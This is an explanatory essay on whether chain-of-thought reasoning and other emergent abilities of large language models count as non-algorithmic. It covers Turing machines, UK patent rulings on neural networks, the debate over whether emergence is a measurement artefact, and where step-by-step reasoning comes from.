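# Do emergent capabilities such as chain-of-thought reasoning show non-algorithmic behaviour in large language models?

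## What is the claim, and what would "non-algorithmic" mean?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, for example by following a question with an answer. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on these models. The models can solve arithmetic puzzles and translate recipes, although the companies that make them never wrote rules for either task. One of the more debated of these abilities is chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out the steps of a multi-step problem and often reaches a right answer that it misses when it replies at once. Some writers infer from such abilities that the models do more than run an algorithm. Whether they are right depends on what "algorithm" means and on which parts of a language model people wrote.

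### How a language model produces text

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The fragments are entries in a fixed vocabulary and need not mean anything by themselves. From this point on, the model does arithmetic.

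For each token the model looks up a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of attention blocks, layers that mix information from earlier tokens into later ones. Keller and Eisenmann's example is the word "bat": its vector may start out with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text. A last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has the score z_i, its probability is

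p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With a toy vocabulary of three tokens and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities come to about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. That completes one forward pass.

A forward pass produces only probabilities for the next token. A short, separate piece of code then picks the token, either by always taking the most probable one (greedy decoding) or by drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities. The chosen token is added to the end of the text, and the longer text goes through the model again. This repeats until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit.

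The arithmetic at each stage uses numbers called weights, and large models have hundreds of billions of them. Engineers write the architecture, which specifies the operations and their order, and the training procedure. They also choose the training text, but they do not write the weights. The weights start as random numbers, and the training procedure adjusts them by going through enormous amounts of text and comparing the model's probabilities with the token that came next. A usual measure of the error is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to that token. In the toy vocabulary above, the error is 2.4 if the 9 per cent token came next and 0.4 if the 67 per cent token did. The procedure calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes those changes, and repeats the process with more text.

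CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, writes in its explainer on emergent abilities that programmers specify the general algorithm for learning from data, but not how the network should reach a given result. For example, they don't enter the fact that apples grow on trees. The explainer uses a borrowed phrase, "discovered, not designed", to describe what a new model can do.

People therefore use "the program" to mean at least three things: the code that trains the model, the code that runs the forward pass and picks tokens, and the weights. Programmers wrote the code but not the weights. Much of the dispute about algorithms comes from switching between these meanings without saying so.

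### One problem, answered twice

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, introduced their technique with a problem that asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. In the ordinary set-up, the prompt began with another problem (Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3) and gave only its answer, 11. The model also gave only an answer, 27, which is wrong. In the second set-up, the prompt included the working for the tennis ball problem (2 cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11). The model then wrote out its own working for the apples, subtracting 20 from 23 to get 3 and adding 6 to get 9, which is right.

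The intermediate steps are called the chain of thought, and getting a model to write them is called chain-of-thought prompting. The two set-ups use the same weights and code and differ only in the text in front of the question. Later forward passes take the written steps as input, so the 3 was already in the input when the model had to produce the 9.

The researchers wrote eight worked examples by hand and used the same eight on four of their five collections of arithmetic problems. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, the share of correct answers more than doubled for OpenAI's largest GPT model and Google's largest PaLM model. The exact wording of the steps seems to matter little. When two other team members wrote their own steps for the same examples, prompts with those steps still led to far more correct answers than prompts that gave only the answers.

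A model can also produce a chain of thought without worked examples. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) lists the instruction "Let's think step by step" among the ways to prompt one. Developers have since trained models to do this without a user asking. Keller and Eisenmann describe these reasoning models, which go through further training so that they produce a sequence of chain-of-thought tokens before responding.

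Nobody wrote a rule for apples or for when to subtract, so the technique is a good test case for the claim that models go beyond algorithms. It also shows why the claim needs care, since the model that answered 27 and the model that answered 9 ran exactly the same code.

### Algorithms, Turing machines and the Church-Turing thesis

The word "algorithm" is much older than electronic computers. *Typologies of Computation viewed through the Prism of Computational Models* (Burgin and Dodig-Crnkovic, 2013) traces it to the Latin form of the name of al-Khowarizmi, a ninth-century mathematician whose treatise brought Hindu numerals to European readers. For a long time it meant the rules that people with the job title "computer" followed when they calculated.

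Logicians later made the idea stricter, under the name "effective method". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), which its editors published in revised form in 2023, lists four conditions:

- A finite number of exact instructions sets the method out.
- Carried out without error, it gives the result in a finite number of steps.
- A human being could, at least in principle, carry it out with nothing but paper and pencil.
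- Doing so takes no insight, intuition or ingenuity.

Long multiplication meets all four conditions. The last applies only to the person carrying out the method, so long multiplication meets it because a clerk can follow the steps without ingenuity, even though inventing them required some.

"Insight" is not an exact word, and in 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing avoided relying on it by describing a simple machine. A Turing machine has an unlimited tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. Every rule has the same form: in this state, on reading this symbol, write that symbol, move one square left or right, and enter that state. A machine can add one to a tally with just two rules. Starting at the left end of a row of strokes, it moves right as long as it reads a stroke; at the first blank it writes a stroke and stops.

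Turing also described a universal machine, which stores another machine's program, its rule table, as data on its own tape and follows it. A language model's weights are likewise stored in memory as data, and they determine what the computer does with a given text.

The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can carry out every procedure that can be carried out mechanically. It has no ordinary proof, because the idea of a mechanical procedure is informal. The main evidence for it is that Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church gave very different definitions that turned out to cover the same functions. Kurt Gödel was not persuaded by Church's version of the thesis but accepted Turing's. Emil Post, another logician of the period, thought it should still be called a working hypothesis.

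The Church-Turing thesis concerns what a person working by rote can calculate, which is a narrower scope than people often give it. Some modern claims about physics or the mind share its name but are at best distantly related to it. Burgin and Dodig-Crnkovic hold that a more general definition of algorithm has overturned the claim that the Turing machine completely defines computation. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen argue in *Large Language Models and the Extended Church-Turing Thesis* (2024) that an extended version of the thesis appears to hold for language models. These disputes give limited support to the claim that language models behave non-algorithmically, because a wider definition of "algorithm" leaves less outside it. Burgin and Dodig-Crnkovic's own catalogue of mathematical models of algorithms includes neural networks.

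A single forward pass of a language model meets the four conditions. The encyclopedia includes ChatGPT among the things that implement effective methods, though only in passing and without an argument. The instructions for a pass, including the weights, are exact and finite, and the pass ends after a fixed number of operations. A person could in principle carry it out with paper and pencil, although it would take far longer than a lifetime. The largest model that Wei and colleagues used had 540 billion weights. At roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight, a clerk who did one operation a second would need about 34,000 years to produce the next token, but the work would require no insight.

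### The argument in three steps

The inference from unprogrammed abilities to non-algorithmic behaviour runs like this:

1. Nobody explicitly programmed the capability.
2. The program's algorithm does not govern what nobody programmed.
3. So the behaviour is non-algorithmic.

The first premise is widely accepted. CSET's explainer calls every ability of a neural network emergent, in the sense used in the study of complex systems, because people design only the network's simple structure and its training algorithm. Havlík, in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), is more cautious and asks whether the word is justified for the abilities that networks acquire. Either way, no one claims that engineers wrote a routine for the cafeteria problem.

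The argument depends mainly on its second premise, which moves from a historical fact about who wrote what to a claim about how the machine works now. The premise is appealing largely because "the program" is ambiguous. If the program is the code that engineers typed, the capability is nowhere in it, but that code still prescribes each multiplication in the forward passes that produce the behaviour. If the program is everything the computer follows, including the weights, it is no longer clear in what sense the capability lies outside it. The conclusion also does not follow from the second premise, because behaviour that one algorithm does not govern may follow a different one, such as an algorithm learned in training.

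A defender of the premise could reply that the rules for multiplying numbers don't refer to apples, so somebody who knew only those rules would not know why the model answered 9. Keller and Eisenmann call the algorithm that turns input text into output text well defined, but they also describe capabilities that researchers fail to predict from the training objective, the data and the architecture. The reply is fair, but it concerns what explains the behaviour, not whether the behaviour follows from instructions.

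The second premise was tested in a dispute over a British patent application. Emotional Perception AI had applied to patent a neural network that recommends music with a similar emotional effect. British law excludes a "program for a computer" as such from patents, so the company had a reason to argue that a trained network is not a program. In *Emotional Perception v Comptroller-General*, the High Court judgment, Sir Anthony Mann records its barrister's argument that there was no program at the level of the network, because no person had given the computer a set of instructions and the network had trained itself. This argument is very close to the step from the first premise to the second. The Patent Office's concession that a network built directly in hardware would run no relevant program also supported it, though Mann chose not to examine whether that concession was correct.

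Mann agreed with the company. In his words, which Mondaq's *The High Court gives guidance on AI patentability* quotes, the network "is not implementing code given to it by a human". The Court of Appeal reversed him in 2024. It treated the weights as instructions, and according to Hogan Lovells' *UK Court of Appeal decides artificial neural networks fall within an exclusion*, a law firm's account of the ruling, it found it irrelevant whether a human or a computer had created them. The last word came in February 2026. The UK Supreme Court's *Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026) describes a neural network as a set of instructions to manipulate data in a particular way, whatever machine it runs on, and therefore as a program. On the origin of the instructions the court was blunt as well. The headnote in IPPT's *UK Supreme Court, 11 February 2026* (2026), a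 patent law report, finds no justification for a legal distinction between instructions that a computer created and those that a human being created. (The company won its appeal all the same, on the ground that its claims also involved hardware.)

The courts' reasoning applies to language models because it relies on features they share with the song-recommending network in the case: numerical input, weights and a fixed series of mathematical operations. The judges were interpreting a patent statute, however, so their decisions do not settle a question in the theory of computation. People with money at stake argued the second premise well in court, but their argument failed at the step from "no person wrote it" to "it is not a set of instructions".

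### Five things that "non-algorithmic" can mean

In its strongest sense, "non-algorithmic" means *uncomputable*: no Turing machine produces the right output for every input. All possible Turing-machine programs can be put in a numbered list, but Georg Cantor proved in 1874 that no such list can include every real number, so there are real numbers whose digits no program generates. A more famous example is the decision problem for first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some". In 1936 Church and Turing independently showed that no effective method can determine, for every formula, whether it is provable.

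Establishing uncomputability requires a proof or a physical component whose operations no Turing machine could reproduce. Test scores cannot establish it, because a Turing machine can reproduce any finite collection of questions and answers by storing the whole collection in its rule table. A Turing machine can also perform the known operations of a forward pass (additions, multiplications and exponentials, all to a limited number of digits), so anyone who claims that a language model does something uncomputable has to name a further ingredient.

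A behaviour can also be called non-algorithmic in the much weaker sense that *no person wrote the rule for it*. The evidence for this is historical, drawn from the code, the training procedure and what the engineers did, and it is already available for language models. But a compiler also translates a programmer's text into processor instructions that no person wrote and that often no person will ever read, and nobody regards the result as non-algorithmic. CSET's explainer gives an example without computers, an ant colony, whose overall behaviour comes from what individual ants do and follows no colony-wide plan.

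Sometimes people mean that nobody could have *foreseen the behaviour without running the system*. The standard example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A cell is alive at the next step if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive now, or if it is alive itself and exactly two of them are. These rules produce shapes that move across the grid and others that create more shapes, and there is no general method for predicting whether a given pattern will die out. Philosophers call this weak emergence, meaning that the large-scale pattern follows from the small-scale rules but can be derived only by running them.

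People often confuse two grades of evidence for unforeseeability. The weaker is a record of failed forecasts, which shows that certain forecasters, with the methods they had, did not see something coming. CSET reports that researchers who made predictions in 2021 badly underestimated how language models would do on certain tasks by 2022, and that the predictions made in 2022 for the following year were much more accurate. That looks more like a gap in the forecasters' knowledge, partly closed within a year, than a barrier in principle. The stronger grade is a mathematical argument that no shortcut exists for predicting the system. Even that would not show that the system is non-algorithmic, because instructions can determine a result that no one can foresee. The Supreme Court makes this point in a passage quoted in CMS's *Emotional perception reaches the top* (CMS is a law firm that acted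 for two professional bodies in the case), and observes that much of the usefulness of computers lies in producing such results.

"Non-algorithmic" could also mean that *the input does not fix the output*. A Geiger counter next to a lump of uranium is non-algorithmic in this sense, since nothing in its settings determines when it will click. A chatbot may also give different answers to the same question, but the random numbers used in picking tokens usually come from a generator that is itself an algorithm and repeats its sequence exactly from the same starting value. The test for a language model is therefore to hold the text, the weights and the random numbers constant and see whether the output still varies. If the random numbers came from uranium instead, the program and input would not fix the output, but the randomness would come from the uranium rather than the model. Computer scientists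 have also long included chance in their models of algorithms, and Burgin and Dodig-Crnkovic's catalogue of such models includes probabilistic Turing machines. The gains from chain-of-thought prompting do not require chance, since Wei and colleagues found them using greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token every time.

The remaining sense is the hardest to define, and probably the one that many people have in mind. A behaviour is non-algorithmic in this sense if it is *not the product of any compact method that somebody could state*. The method for long multiplication fits on a page. People recognise their friends' faces without being able to say how, and there may be no page-long method that would work. A telephone directory is a clearer case. Looking up a number is mechanical, yet no rule shorter than the directory itself takes one from the names to the numbers. An expert witness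 on whom Emotional Perception relied seems to have had something like this in mind when he told the High Court that machine learning does not process data "on a step-by-step instructional basis". That is reasonable as a remark about hand-written "if this, then that" rules, but wrong as a statement about the arithmetic, which does go step by step.

Evidence about this sense of the claim has to come from inside the model. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly uses the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for describing any information-processing system: the problem it solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical machinery that carries out the procedure. Kelly argues that for language models, the training objective and the hardware are well understood, but the procedure remains poorly characterised. This leaves the claim open without supporting it, because failure to find a compact method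 is weak evidence that there is none, particularly this early in the search. If researchers do find one for a given task and show by intervention that the model uses it, the claim is false for that task but could still be true for others, so each ability has to be assessed separately.

Only uncomputability would make a behaviour non-algorithmic in the formal sense. The other four are compatible with a computer following exact instructions, and no amount of evidence for them is evidence for uncomputability. The three-step argument is tempting because its premise is true in the sense that no person wrote the rule, and its conclusion uses "non-algorithmic", which most readers will understand in the formal sense.

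### Beyond whose control?

People also speak of behaviour "beyond algorithmic control", a phrase that covers two claims requiring different evidence. The first is that the code, weights, input and random draws do not together account for the behaviour. Showing this would mean finding a step in the computation whose result differs from the one those four determine, with no hardware fault to explain it. The second is that the system's makers did not intend the behaviour and cannot reliably prevent it or train it away. The evidence for this claim is incidents and failed attempts at correction, and it can be true of a system that follows its program perfectly.

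In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one of the first programs to copy itself across the internet. Administrators might try to fool it by falsely reporting that a copy was already running, so Morris had it install itself one time in seven even when it got that report. Copies piled up on thousands of computers until many were too slow to use. Morris had no way to call the program back, even though it was following his instructions on every machine.

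## Is chain-of-thought reasoning an emergent capability?

The paper that introduced chain-of-thought prompting also made it a standard example of emergence. Wei and colleagues tested models of very different sizes and found that worked examples in the prompt made small models slightly worse at arithmetic problems and large ones much better. They called this an emergent ability, meaning one that appears only above a certain model size. The term can also imply that large models contain something smaller ones lack altogether. Since 2023, researchers have disputed whether the measurements support even the narrower meaning.

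### What the 2022 papers measured

Three of the model families in the test, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA and PaLM, came in several sizes. Some of the scores on GSM8K, the set of mathematical word problems, were as follows.

| Model | Weights (billions) | Correct without steps (%) | Correct with steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.35 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 15.6 | 46.9 |
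| LaMDA | 8 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| LaMDA | 137 | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| PaLM | 8 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 | 17.9 | 56.9 |

The small models wrote steps that were fluent but illogical. Their text often repeated itself or never reached an answer that the researchers could mark.

Wei and colleagues say that chain-of-thought prompting begins to help at about 100 billion parameters, but this only loosely fits their own results. It tripled the GSM8K score of the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model. It did not help the 8-billion PaLM model, and they tested no PaLM model between those sizes, so the gains could have begun anywhere in that range. On some other tasks, smaller models improved. Google's UL2, with 20 billion parameters, gained next to nothing on GSM8K but went from 34 to 51 per cent on commonsense questions. When the task was to join the last letters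 of two words ("Lady Gaga" gives "ya"), chain-of-thought prompting raised the 8-billion LaMDA model's score from 1.5 to about 11 per cent. The largest LaMDA model, however, did worse with chain-of-thought prompting than without it on a set of multiple-choice algebra problems.

Wei and colleagues also examined what changed between the two larger PaLM models. On a problem about how many 6-inch pieces can be cut from 4 feet of wire, the 62-billion-parameter model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while the 540-billion-parameter model converted 4 feet to 48 inches, divided by 6 and answered 8. The researchers sorted 45 of the smaller model's wrong answers into misunderstandings, missing steps and other errors, and the larger model fixed a substantial share of each kind. Judging by inspection alone, this looks like a falling rate of ordinary mistakes.

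Jason Wei was also the lead author of a survey that set out the general idea. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, counted an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. They measured scale mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. On their graphs the score stays near the level of random guessing over a wide range of compute and then rises well above it. Among their examples are:

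- three-digit addition and subtraction, which appeared in GPT-3 at 13 billion weights and about 2 × 10²² operations;
- MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, at 175 billion weights and 3 × 10²³ operations, again in GPT-3;
- Word in Context, a test of word meaning, at 540 billion weights and 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations in PaLM;
- chain-of-thought prompting on mathematical word problems, at 68 billion weights and 1.3 × 10²³ operations in LaMDA.

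Experts misjudged what scale could achieve on the Word in Context benchmark. GPT-3 failed it at every size, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be at fault. PaLM later passed because it was larger, without the major changes they had proposed.

Wei, Tay and colleagues list chain-of-thought prompting as emergent under a separate rule, because it is a technique rather than a task. They count a technique as emergent if it makes no difference, or does harm, until models reach a certain size. Emergence here therefore means that models above that size score higher with reasoning steps than without them.

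### How steady improvement can look like a jump

In 2023 the Stanford University computer scientists Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the apparent jumps in ability come from the way researchers mark the answers.

Their argument starts from a regularity that nobody in the dispute denies. As models grow, the average error per token falls smoothly, roughly as a power law. If N is the number of weights, the error is about (N/c)^α, where c is a constant and α is a negative number. The error is −log p, so the probability of getting one token right is

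p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

which also rises smoothly. Now suppose that an answer is k tokens long and earns a mark only if every token is right. If the tokens are right or wrong independently of one another, the chance of a mark is p^k. For an answer of ten tokens:

| Chance that each token is right | Expected wrong tokens out of 10 | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
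| 0.7 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

The model's score hardly changes between the first two rows, where errors fall by two in every ten tokens, but rises by 55 percentage points between the last two, where errors fall by less than one in ten. Small test sets exaggerate the effect. A model with a 0.001 chance of answering each question correctly will most likely score zero on a 100-question test, and so will appear to lack the ability.

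The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that accuracy on three-digit addition rises from 1 per cent at 6 billion weights to 8 per cent at 13 billion and 80 per cent at 175 billion, which looks like a sudden jump. If we treat each answer as three independent digits, the accuracy per digit is the cube root of the score, or about 22, 43 and 93 per cent, which is a much less abrupt rise. Treating the digits as independent is a simplification, as Schaeffer and colleagues admit for their own formula, since a forgotten carry can make the next digit wrong too.

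"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tests whether apparent jumps in ability come from the way answers are marked. GPT-3 models were given two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, and their scores on longer answers jumped with model size under exact marking. When the researchers marked the same outputs by the number of wrong digits, the improvement was smooth. With a larger test set, even the smallest model scored above chance under exact marking. The researchers also found that over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities others had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two ways of marking, exact match and multiple choice. Finally, they deliberately produced an apparent jump in a small network that reconstructs photographs. The network improves smoothly with size, but it seems to acquire the ability suddenly if researchers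 count only the pictures whose error falls below a chosen cut-off.

Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". The paper makes a weaker claim, that researchers' analyses created some of the reported emergent abilities. It does not deny that language models can have such abilities.

Schaeffer and colleagues did not test chain-of-thought reasoning, but the same arithmetic applies. Only the final answer is marked, and nearly every step has to be right for that answer to be right. Suppose a problem takes four steps. A model that gets each step right 45 per cent of the time will solve about 4 per cent of such problems, and one that gets each step right 75 per cent of the time will solve about 32 per cent. Those results are close to PaLM's scores with chain-of-thought prompting at 8 and 62 billion parameters, although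 the four steps are an assumption and nobody measured the models' accuracy per step.

The same arithmetic could explain why writing out reasoning steps makes small models less accurate. Each step is another chance to make a mistake, so a model that gets most steps wrong is more accurate when it answers directly. As model size increases, accuracy with steps would then start slightly below accuracy without steps and end far above it. Two smooth curves can cross this way at a specific model size without any sudden change there.

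There is some direct evidence that models with failing scores can do part of the reasoning. Wei and colleagues read 50 of the largest LaMDA model's wrong solutions to GSM8K problems and judged 46 per cent of them almost correct, with a slip in calculation or one step missing, though all of them scored zero. On another set of word problems, UL2, which has 20 billion weights, scored 10 per cent without steps and 12.5 per cent with them, but 28 per cent once a calculator program did the sums in its written equations. So UL2 often set up the right sums but calculated them wrongly. Exact marking of the final answer gives such a solution the same zero as one that is wrong throughout.

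### Jumps that remain under other measures

One can accept all of this and still think the jumps matter, because people who use a model usually need the whole answer to be right, as with an invoice, where a single wrong digit is an error. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper on making advanced AI safe, observes that for general capabilities "we ultimately care about the nonlinear metric". It adds that researchers may find the smooth measure only after they have seen the jump, and that it is unclear whether they can predict the useful score from the smooth one. That seems right to me for anyone who has to forecast what the next model will do. But a jump can matter in practice even if nothing abrupt happened inside the model.

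Other researchers have looked for jumps that remain when the measure is changed. Wei, Tay and colleagues had already pointed out that many of their examples are multiple-choice tests, which have no long answers in which small errors could accumulate. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on the same text and tested them at regular intervals on twelve sets of questions, including multiple-choice ones. They plotted the scores against the pre-training loss, which is the average of −log p over the training text, rather than against model size.

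On eight of the twelve sets, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, which included MMLU and GSM8K with written steps, scores for models of all three sizes stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose gradually. A loss of 2.2 means the model typically gives the right next token a probability of about 11 per cent.

Du and colleagues then repeated the analysis of MMLU with smooth measures and still found the corner. One measure was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth. It improved before the threshold, as Schaeffer's argument predicts. But a model that gives each of four options a probability of 25 per cent gets a Brier score of 0.75, where lower is better, and no model beat that figure until its loss reached the threshold. The early improvement therefore only brought models closer to an even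 guess. This is good evidence against the view that smooth measures remove every threshold. It is weaker evidence about chain-of-thought reasoning, because Du and colleagues marked GSM8K only by exact match, and the way errors multiply could still explain the corner there.

A jump may also depend on the random seed, a number that determines a model's initial weights and the order of its training text. Most scaling graphs show one training run per size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models hundreds of times with different seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one that had largely learned to add the longer numbers and one that had not. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually. A graph of one run per size shows a jump wherever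 it passes from the failing cluster to the successful one, and with other seeds the same task gives a nearly straight line.

The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure of error, so the scoring did not create them. They found the same pattern on MMLU after resetting the last layer of a half-billion-parameter model and retraining it 80 times, though much of the difference there came from whether the model had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format at all. The addition task also had a real minimum size, as models with a single layer never managed the longer sums, however wide they were.

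Researchers can explain why some tasks have such a minimum. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, cannot solve without a certain number of layers. The paper presents this as a counterexample to the mirage argument. The counterexample is convincing for that task, but it does not show that the jumps of 2022 had the same cause.

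The dispute has since narrowed. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, the choice of measure explains some reported jumps, while others also appear in continuous measures and in internal representations during a single training run. It is still unclear which of these jumps reflect a real change of mechanism.

### What became of the size threshold

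Wei, Tay and colleagues expected abilities to emerge in smaller models over time, and some had done so before their survey appeared. PaLM with 62 billion weights did better than chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where models more than twice its size had not. Training models to follow instructions at first seemed to work only at 68 billion weights or more, but another team soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion.

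Written steps had also helped far smaller models when developers trained them to write steps rather than only showing them examples in a prompt. The survey includes an experiment on eight-digit addition in which writing out intermediate results began to help at 40 million weights, well over a thousand times fewer than the threshold for prompting on word problems. Addition is much more uniform than word problems, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training. But the experiment does show that a model does not need tens of billions of weights to benefit from written steps.

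Developers have since extended this to general reasoning through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released small models that it had trained on the written reasoning of its large model R1. The smallest has about 1.5 billion weights and writes long chains of thought without worked examples in the prompt. Models therefore don't need 100 billion weights to reason in steps, although the models of 2022 needed that many to produce useful steps through prompting alone.

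Distillation is compatible with one version of the size claim. A model may need more weights to learn a skill from ordinary text than from good examples, and a small model can learn from a large model's solutions only after someone has trained the large one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook treatment, still lists multi-step reasoning among the abilities that appear suddenly with scale, though it adds that others contest the suddenness.

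### Is it only in-context learning?

Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024), in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, questioned an assumption behind the dispute about curves, that the tests measure the abilities they are named after. In-context learning is picking up a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. If a large model succeeds only when the prompt contains examples, its size may have improved its use of examples rather than its grasp of the task. Training a model to follow instructions can mislead in a similar way about what the model has gained from size. Lu and colleagues therefore tried to separate what models do with such help from what they do without it. They concluded that the supposedly emergent abilities come from a combination of in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language.

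Chain-of-thought prompting with worked examples fits this account almost by definition. If Lu and colleagues are right, many surprising abilities reduce to a few, which makes them less mysterious as a group. But the remaining abilities still include in-context learning, which lets a model extract a procedure from a few examples and apply it to new numbers. Nobody programmed that ability either, and the account leaves open how the model extracts the procedure.

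TU Darmstadt's *LLMs* (2024), a press release from the university that led the study, went further and reported no evidence that language models were developing general "intelligent" behaviour that would let them think in a complex way. The study separated the effects of prompts from other abilities, which is not enough to establish so broad a claim. The finding also concerns the models of its time. Reasoning models, which developers train largely by reinforcement learning, need no worked examples.

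### A stricter standard for emergence

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, object to how both sides use the word "emergence". They argue that in the study of complex systems, emergence requires a new, shorter description that still predicts what the system will do, and has little to do with surprise or sudden jumps. Their standard example is a fluid. Water could be described by the position and momentum of every molecule, but engineers successfully predict its behaviour from a few bulk quantities, such as pressure and mass, without referring to molecules. These quantities are coarse-grained, meaning they leave out detail that makes no difference to the prediction.

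Krakauer and colleagues want more than a high score as evidence of emergence in a language model. They want evidence that the network has formed its own coarse-grained representations and that these produce the successful performance. They list conditions, at least some of which should hold, including a new internal organisation as the system grows, compressed representations that the model itself uses, and skills that transfer between tasks. Training makes emergence harder to prove. A crystal gets its properties from simple parts that nobody adjusted, whereas training adjusts every weight of a language model individually, using an enormous amount of human text. An ability built piece by piece in this way might not need a compact description.

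By this standard, GSM8K scores do not establish whether chain-of-thought reasoning is emergent. A chain of thought such as "23 − 20 = 3, 3 + 6 = 9" is much shorter than a list of 540 billion weights, but it would qualify as the compact description that Krakauer and colleagues ask for only if the written steps, or some internal counterpart of them, produced the answer. Nobody can tell from the text whether they did.

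Under their standard, showing that chain-of-thought reasoning is emergent would weaken the case that it is non-algorithmic, whereas some writers infer non-algorithmic behaviour from emergence. A short internal description that predicts how a model solves a class of problems would be very close to a statement of the method it uses. If researchers found such a description for word problems, chain-of-thought reasoning would count as emergent in the strict sense, but it would no longer be non-algorithmic in the sense of lacking a compact method.

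### What the shape of a curve can reveal about algorithms

Sharp jumps are common in ordinary programs. A program that adds numbers up to 999 column by column but never carries gets a sum right only if no column adds up to more than 9, which happens for about 17 per cent of random pairs. Adding the rule for carrying raises the score to 100 per cent. Krakauer and colleagues argue that a similar leap, in a program that works only once its last control loop is in place, does not make the result emergent. A jump in a language model's score could likewise mean that training had completed a method whose parts were of little use separately.

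A smooth curve is no better as evidence of how a model works inside. A program that looked up sums in a stored table would improve steadily as the table grew, and a program that used a general method might also improve steadily as it applied the method more reliably. Both programs are algorithms, although only the second has a compact method. No curve could show that a process is uncomputable either, since a curve is only a finite set of test scores.

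Researchers have to intervene in the network to find out which kind of process produces the answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, requires this kind of evidence before calling a capability emergent at the level of mechanism. The interventions include switching off parts of the network and copying internal activity from one run into another. If a model had a separate part for carrying, switching it off should cause errors in sums that need a carry but not in others.

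## Where does step-by-step reasoning come from if nobody programmed it?

The first premise of the three-step argument is that nobody explicitly programmed the capability. That is true of the code, but people also choose the training text, the wording of prompts and, for reasoning models, which results earn a reward. Any of these could have supplied a way of reasoning.

### Worked steps in the training text

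A model that learns to predict textbooks, proofs, commented code and answers on homework forums has to predict many written steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model R1, gives some details of such text. DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a base model, which is a model that has only been through pre-training, the first stage of training on ordinary text. The pre-training text was 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. It included a substantial amount of mathematics and code, so DeepSeek infers that V3-Base was trained on a good deal of written reasoning. Some of the web pages contained answers generated by OpenAI's models.

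*Why Can Large Language Models Generate Correct Chain-of-Thoughts?* (Tutunov, Grosnit and colleagues, 2023) presents a theory that assumes a model has learned the statistics of human text, and that each chain of thought in that text belongs to a hidden context, such as arithmetic. Worked examples in a prompt make the context easier to infer. Under these assumptions, the probability that the model gives to a chain of thought after N examples differs from its probability in real text by at most ρ^N, where ρ is a number below 1 that depends on how ambiguous the language is. If ρ were 0.5, the difference would be at most about 0.06 after four examples and 0.004 after eight. Because this bound is relative to human text, the theory predicts correct steps only where people usually write correct ones.

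None of this explains why writing out steps would improve the answer when they add no new facts about the world. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) argue in *Why think step by step?* that the benefit arises because documents tend to cover a few closely related things. Their example is a question about the climate of France's capital. An encyclopedia page about France names Paris as the capital but typically doesn't describe the city's climate, which the page about Paris does. A model that first writes that the capital is Paris can use what it learned from both pages.

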